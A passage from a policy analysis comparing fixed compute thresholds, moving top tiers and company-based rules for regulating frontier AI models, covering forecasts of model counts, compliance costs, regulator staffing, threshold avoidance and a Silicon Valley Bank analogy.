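The 165 is a running total of every model that has ever passed the threshold, whereas the 14 to 16 are new models in a single year. To compare them fairly, one can subtract the median total for the end of 2027, about 117, from the 165. That leaves about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times as many as a top tier with a window of one would gain. (The difference between two medians is only an approximation of the yearly number.)

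The gap is wider for the number of models a regulator has to watch at any one time. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a model leaves the top tier after at most seventeen months, so a tier that gains 15 models a year never holds more than about 21. Under the fixed threshold, all 165 models stay in scope unless their providers withdraw them.

The best available check on the forecast is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which contains 33 models. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule them out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list doesn't give the number for late 2026, but it is compatible with the forecast. The count would have to grow by about two thirds a year from mid-2025 to reach 117 at the end of 2027, and it had grown from one to 33 in little more than two years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

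Even the 33 are uncertain, because Epoch AI has high-precision compute estimates for only nine of them and no figure for eight. Where developers disclose too little, it infers a language model's compute from its test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 25 models with a figure, 12 are within that factor of the threshold. A tier with a window of one would have kept six of the 25: Grok 3, the largest model on the list, and five others that used at least a tenth as much compute.

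A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), covers models above 10^26 FLOP. It starts from the likely investment in the largest run, calculates how much compute that buys, and spreads compute over the other models as in the past. Its median scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the number grows at a steady rate in between, it will be about 120 at the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's range. But the scenarios for 2030 range widely, from 61 models in the conservative one to 528 in the aggressive one.

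Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do. Its median scenario has 11 models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which works out to about nine in 2028. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI counts a new model only when a developer trains one from scratch, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one. It also leaves out models that aren't notable, for instance because few people use or cite them. A law that treated each major version as a separate model would cover more.

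Both forecasts suggest that a regulator running a combined scheme can plan its staff for the top tier much more easily than for the models above any fixed threshold. With a window of one, it can expect between nine and 16 new top-tier models a year.

### What the duties cost a developer

No settled public figure exists for what the EU's top-tier duties cost a provider, but the duties indicate what kinds of cost to expect. Under the Code of Practice, a provider has to decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who independently checks it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testers need the computing power to run the model, and the developer could otherwise use it to serve customers or train its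 next model.

Some of these costs arise once per company and others once per model. A company writes one safety framework and sets up one chain of responsibility, but it needs a full risk assessment before each model goes on the market. It also runs lighter tests at intervals, triggered for instance by a certain amount of training compute or a wider release. If p companies have a yearly cost of P each, and m new models cost M each to assess, the total for a year is

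C = p × P + m × M

Suppose, with invented figures, that P is $3 million, M is $2 million, and 15 companies are in scope. A fixed threshold that covers 48 new models in 2028 would cost $141 million in total, while a moving top tier that covers 15 would cost $75 million. The cost falls by less than half, although the number of models falls by more than two thirds, because the same companies still need their frameworks and staff. Raising the threshold saves more when it takes whole companies out of scope.

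The same bill is also a much greater burden for a small developer. A company that releases one model a year would pay $5 million under these assumptions. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at the chip prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, so compliance would add about 70 percent. It would add about 1.4 percent to the cost of a run the size of Grok 4. A fixed threshold burdens small developers more as the frontier advances, because the companies just above the threshold are no longer among the richest in the industry.

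The Code allows simplified ways of complying for small and medium-sized companies where this is proportionate, and they may be exempt from some of the reporting. It also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing would help most with tests for known hazards, since every developer needs much the same test of whether a model would help someone with a known biological weapon. Tests for unfamiliar abilities are harder to share, because nobody yet knows what they should contain.

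### Staff for the regulator

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the upper-class duties. Their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, calls for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to carry out the Act as a whole.

The assumption about providers may hold longer than the one about models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, some of which may not offer their models in Europe. If the same dozen companies account for most of the growth, the AI Office will deal with about as many companies as the chairs expected, but each will bring it several models a year.

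The next table divides the unit's staff by the number of new models in 2028, first using its present 36 people and then the chairs' figure of 100. It assumes that everyone in the unit works only on these models.

| Threshold | New models in 2028 | Person-years per model with 36 staff | Person-years per model with 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | About 48 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | About 15 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

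With its current staff and a moving tier, the unit could spend slightly more time on each model than with 100 people and the fixed threshold. The actual time per model would be lower in both cases, because the same people also deal with older models, incidents and disputes.

Formal enforcement takes up much of that time. According to Mondaq, each formal request to a model provider must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office may then evaluate the model itself. The informal dialogues that the European Commission prefers take less work for both sides, as long as the providers cooperate.

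Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for an office of this size, and it amounts to running an informal top tier inside the EU's larger upper class. But the other providers still have the duties and the legal costs that come with them, while regulators have little time to check whether they comply.

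The chairs say the Commission must change how it recruits, because more money alone wouldn't be enough. They point to the UK AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff much more than the government normally does, approaches candidates directly (even travelling to California) and hires them quickly. It has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind this way.

The chairs also want a foresight unit. They write that the AI Office's staff have so many urgent deadlines that it is nobody's job to follow the frontier and work out what it means for the Office. That would be a serious problem for a moving top tier, because a regulator can't tell where the threshold should be without watching the frontier. Epoch AI's work on its list shows the effort involved. Its researchers went through recent releases from the large developers, several leaderboards (including Chinese ones)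 and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and still couldn't settle 22 cases. A regulator can demand the figures from developers, but it would need a similar search to find those who hadn't reported.

### The cost of having lines at all

Every threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. By the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a developer who planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but stops at 10^25 loses 0.168 × ln(1.1), or about 0.016, on the capability scale. Better methods make up for that in about three weeks, so the developer gives up little to avoid every upper-class duty. A developer who planned to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about seven and a half months by stopping at the same point, which is much harder to accept in a competitive market.

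Avoiding the extra duties is therefore easier for models slightly above the line than for those far above it. The larger the jump in duties, the more developers will find avoidance worthwhile. A combined scheme can divide one large jump into two smaller ones by requiring testing at the lower line and the heavier duties at the upper. But developers then have two lines to stay just below, and the regulator has two sets of borderline cases. If a line moves, developers can also wait for it to rise.

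Borderline cases lead to disputes about how to count compute, especially when governments use different methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the questions a compute rule has to answer. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training? If a company uses a regulated model to invent a better architecture, should a small model with that architecture be regulated too? They claim only that each question has several reasonable answers. Two American states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether a model is above it.

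Changing the thresholds adds to the uncertainty, and the two thresholds in a combined scheme move in opposite directions. When the top tier's threshold rises, some models leave the tier. Their developers save money from then on, but they may already have hired people and signed contracts for duties that no longer apply. When a compute threshold for the hazard floor falls, the law starts to cover developers who had no reason to expect it, possibly for models they released years before. A legislature could apply the lower threshold only to new training runs, but then older models between the old and new thresholds would stay out of scope, including any that are dangerous.

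The fairest approach is probably for the regulator to test older models at its own expense and impose duties on a developer only if it finds a dangerous ability. Even then, the developer of an open-weight model could do little, because copies are already in circulation.

### Testing for the hazard floor

The floor's testing also becomes more expensive as the testing line falls, because more models are above it. A line that starts at 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^23 in a little over four years if it fell threefold a year, and in about two and a half years if it fell sixfold. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. It considered fewer than half of them notable, so most of the models a regulator would need to look at are ones few people have heard of.

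Nobody could study each of these models as thoroughly as Hong and colleagues studied the models of mid-2025. A trial large enough to detect a doubling in novices' success would need more than 600 people for eight weeks, or about 4,800 person-weeks, not counting laboratory staff. A regulator might manage one such trial every year or two, on the model it considers most dangerous. It would have to rely on written or automated tests for the others, and use the trial to check how well those tests predict what novices can do in a laboratory.

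Cheap screening tests could keep the cost of the floor modest. Suppose that screening a model for known hazards costs $10,000, and that one model in 20 does well enough to need the $2 million assessment from the earlier example. Screening 324 models would cost about $3.2 million, and assessing the 16 that need it would cost $32 million, slightly more than assessing all 15 new models in the top tier. Nearly all the money would go on these assessments, so the cost of the floor depends largely on how many harmless models the screening tests flag by mistake. A test of general biology knowledge would flag a large share of harmless models, since many ordinary models now do well on such tests.

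Developers could run the screening themselves, but they would have little incentive to do it well. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a dangerous property triggers regulation, a company has a reason not to investigate it or disclose what it finds. Most of what the public knows about the dangers of large developers' models now comes from those developers, so a badly designed floor could leave everyone knowing less. Requiring companies to test, with penalties for those that don't, would solve part of this problem, but a company could still test half-heartedly. The best protection against that is an independent tester who can repeat the work, though a small developer or a university group may not be able to afford one.

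### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of this expense comes from choosing the wrong target. They want the duties to depend on the size of the company. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

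One argument for basing rules on a company's spending rather than a model's training compute is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which got better results by thinking for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it had almost certainly used much less training compute than the usual thresholds. Regulators have to update a compute-based rule after a change like this, but OpenAI was a large AI company both before and after o1. Lawmakers who aren't specialists can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

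Company rules also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small, unregulated models together, or combine a capable model that lacks secret information about biological weapons with a weaker one that has it. The Hugging Face intrusion was partly this kind of problem, because it depended on how OpenAI had set up its test as well as on the two models' capabilities.

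A company rule would also reduce disputes over when a modified model counts as a new one and needs a new report, which a developer has to know under a model rule. The developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in any of its models, and separately before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. This would turn part of the cost per model in the formula above into a cost per company.

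A company could try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by spreading its research over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law can already treat related firms as one, for example in banking and labour disputes. They add that such a move would be easy to spot because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that small developers can release dangerous models. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2.7 million in chip time at the 2024 prices. A company could do more than 300 such runs a year and still spend less than $1 billion. Staff and failed experiments would use up much of that budget, but a developer could clearly stay well below the limit and still match the leading models of a year or two before. If those models could help a novice make a weapon, the company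 rule would cover the developers that first built them but not smaller ones that later released equally dangerous models openly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they say they don't have "any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms had such models, but they doubt the number would stay that small. Strict controls on who may possess or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about investing in defences, such as making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also think the largest developers would need special oversight even if dangerous abilities spread, since their newest systems could do things that cheap ones could not.

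In a footnote, they allow that the law might also cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers draft that trigger cautiously. Such a trigger would be a hazard floor, so a combined scheme could use their approach for its top tier, where it would save the most money, and keep testing models for the floor. The regulator would no longer need to calculate the frontier's exact position to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. It would still have to find and test the small models, and regulating by company would not reduce that cost.

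A company rule can also become outdated. As more firms spend $1 billion a year on AI, the top tier will grow, although more slowly than under a fixed compute threshold. A firm that develops a new method on a budget of $300 million would be outside the tier, even if it had the most advanced model. To cover that case, the law could also include any developer whose model matches the leading models in tests.

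### What happened when Congress raised a bank threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan model their approach on banking, because American banks have different duties depending on their size. After the financial crisis of 2008, banks with at least $50 billion in assets came under stricter federal rules. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, largely to spare mid-sized banks the cost of complying. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion or more, and in 2019 it sorted the large banks into categories, with lighter requirements for the smaller ones.

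Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. It was above the old threshold the whole time and never reached the new one. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning.

That April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review. He put much of the blame on the bank's managers, but he also criticised the supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. He concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision in those years had made effective oversight harder. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced a stricter requirement for assets it could quickly turn into cash, and in December 2022 it would have been about 9 percent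 short.

Parts of this would apply to AI. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, and its supervision didn't keep up as it moved from one category to the next. An AI developer can grow even faster. The review also suggests that relaxing a rule may lead supervisors to demand less of the companies still in scope, because staff may take the change as a sign that they should. The bank's size was also a poor measure of its danger. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news. A rule based on uninsured deposits could have identified the bank as a risk at $71 billion as well as at $211 billion, much as a capability floor can catch a dangerous model of any size.

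But a bank below the threshold is still regulated. Silicon Valley Bank had examiners, capital requirements and a list of problems it had been told to fix, whereas a model below an AI threshold may have no supervisor. Size also matters more in banking, because a large bank does more damage when it fails than a small one with the same faults, while a small model that can help with a weapon may be as dangerous as a large one. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government limited the harm by guaranteeing all of its deposits. It couldn't do anything comparable about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

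The top tier's threshold also becomes outdated much faster than the bank threshold. Congress raised the bank threshold fivefold, about as much as the largest training runs grow in a single year. An AI regulator who raised the top tier's threshold fivefold after a year would only keep the tier at its original distance from the frontier, so the failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a weak argument against doing so. It is a better argument against raising the hazard floor to save money, because the newly exempt models would be as dangerous as before.
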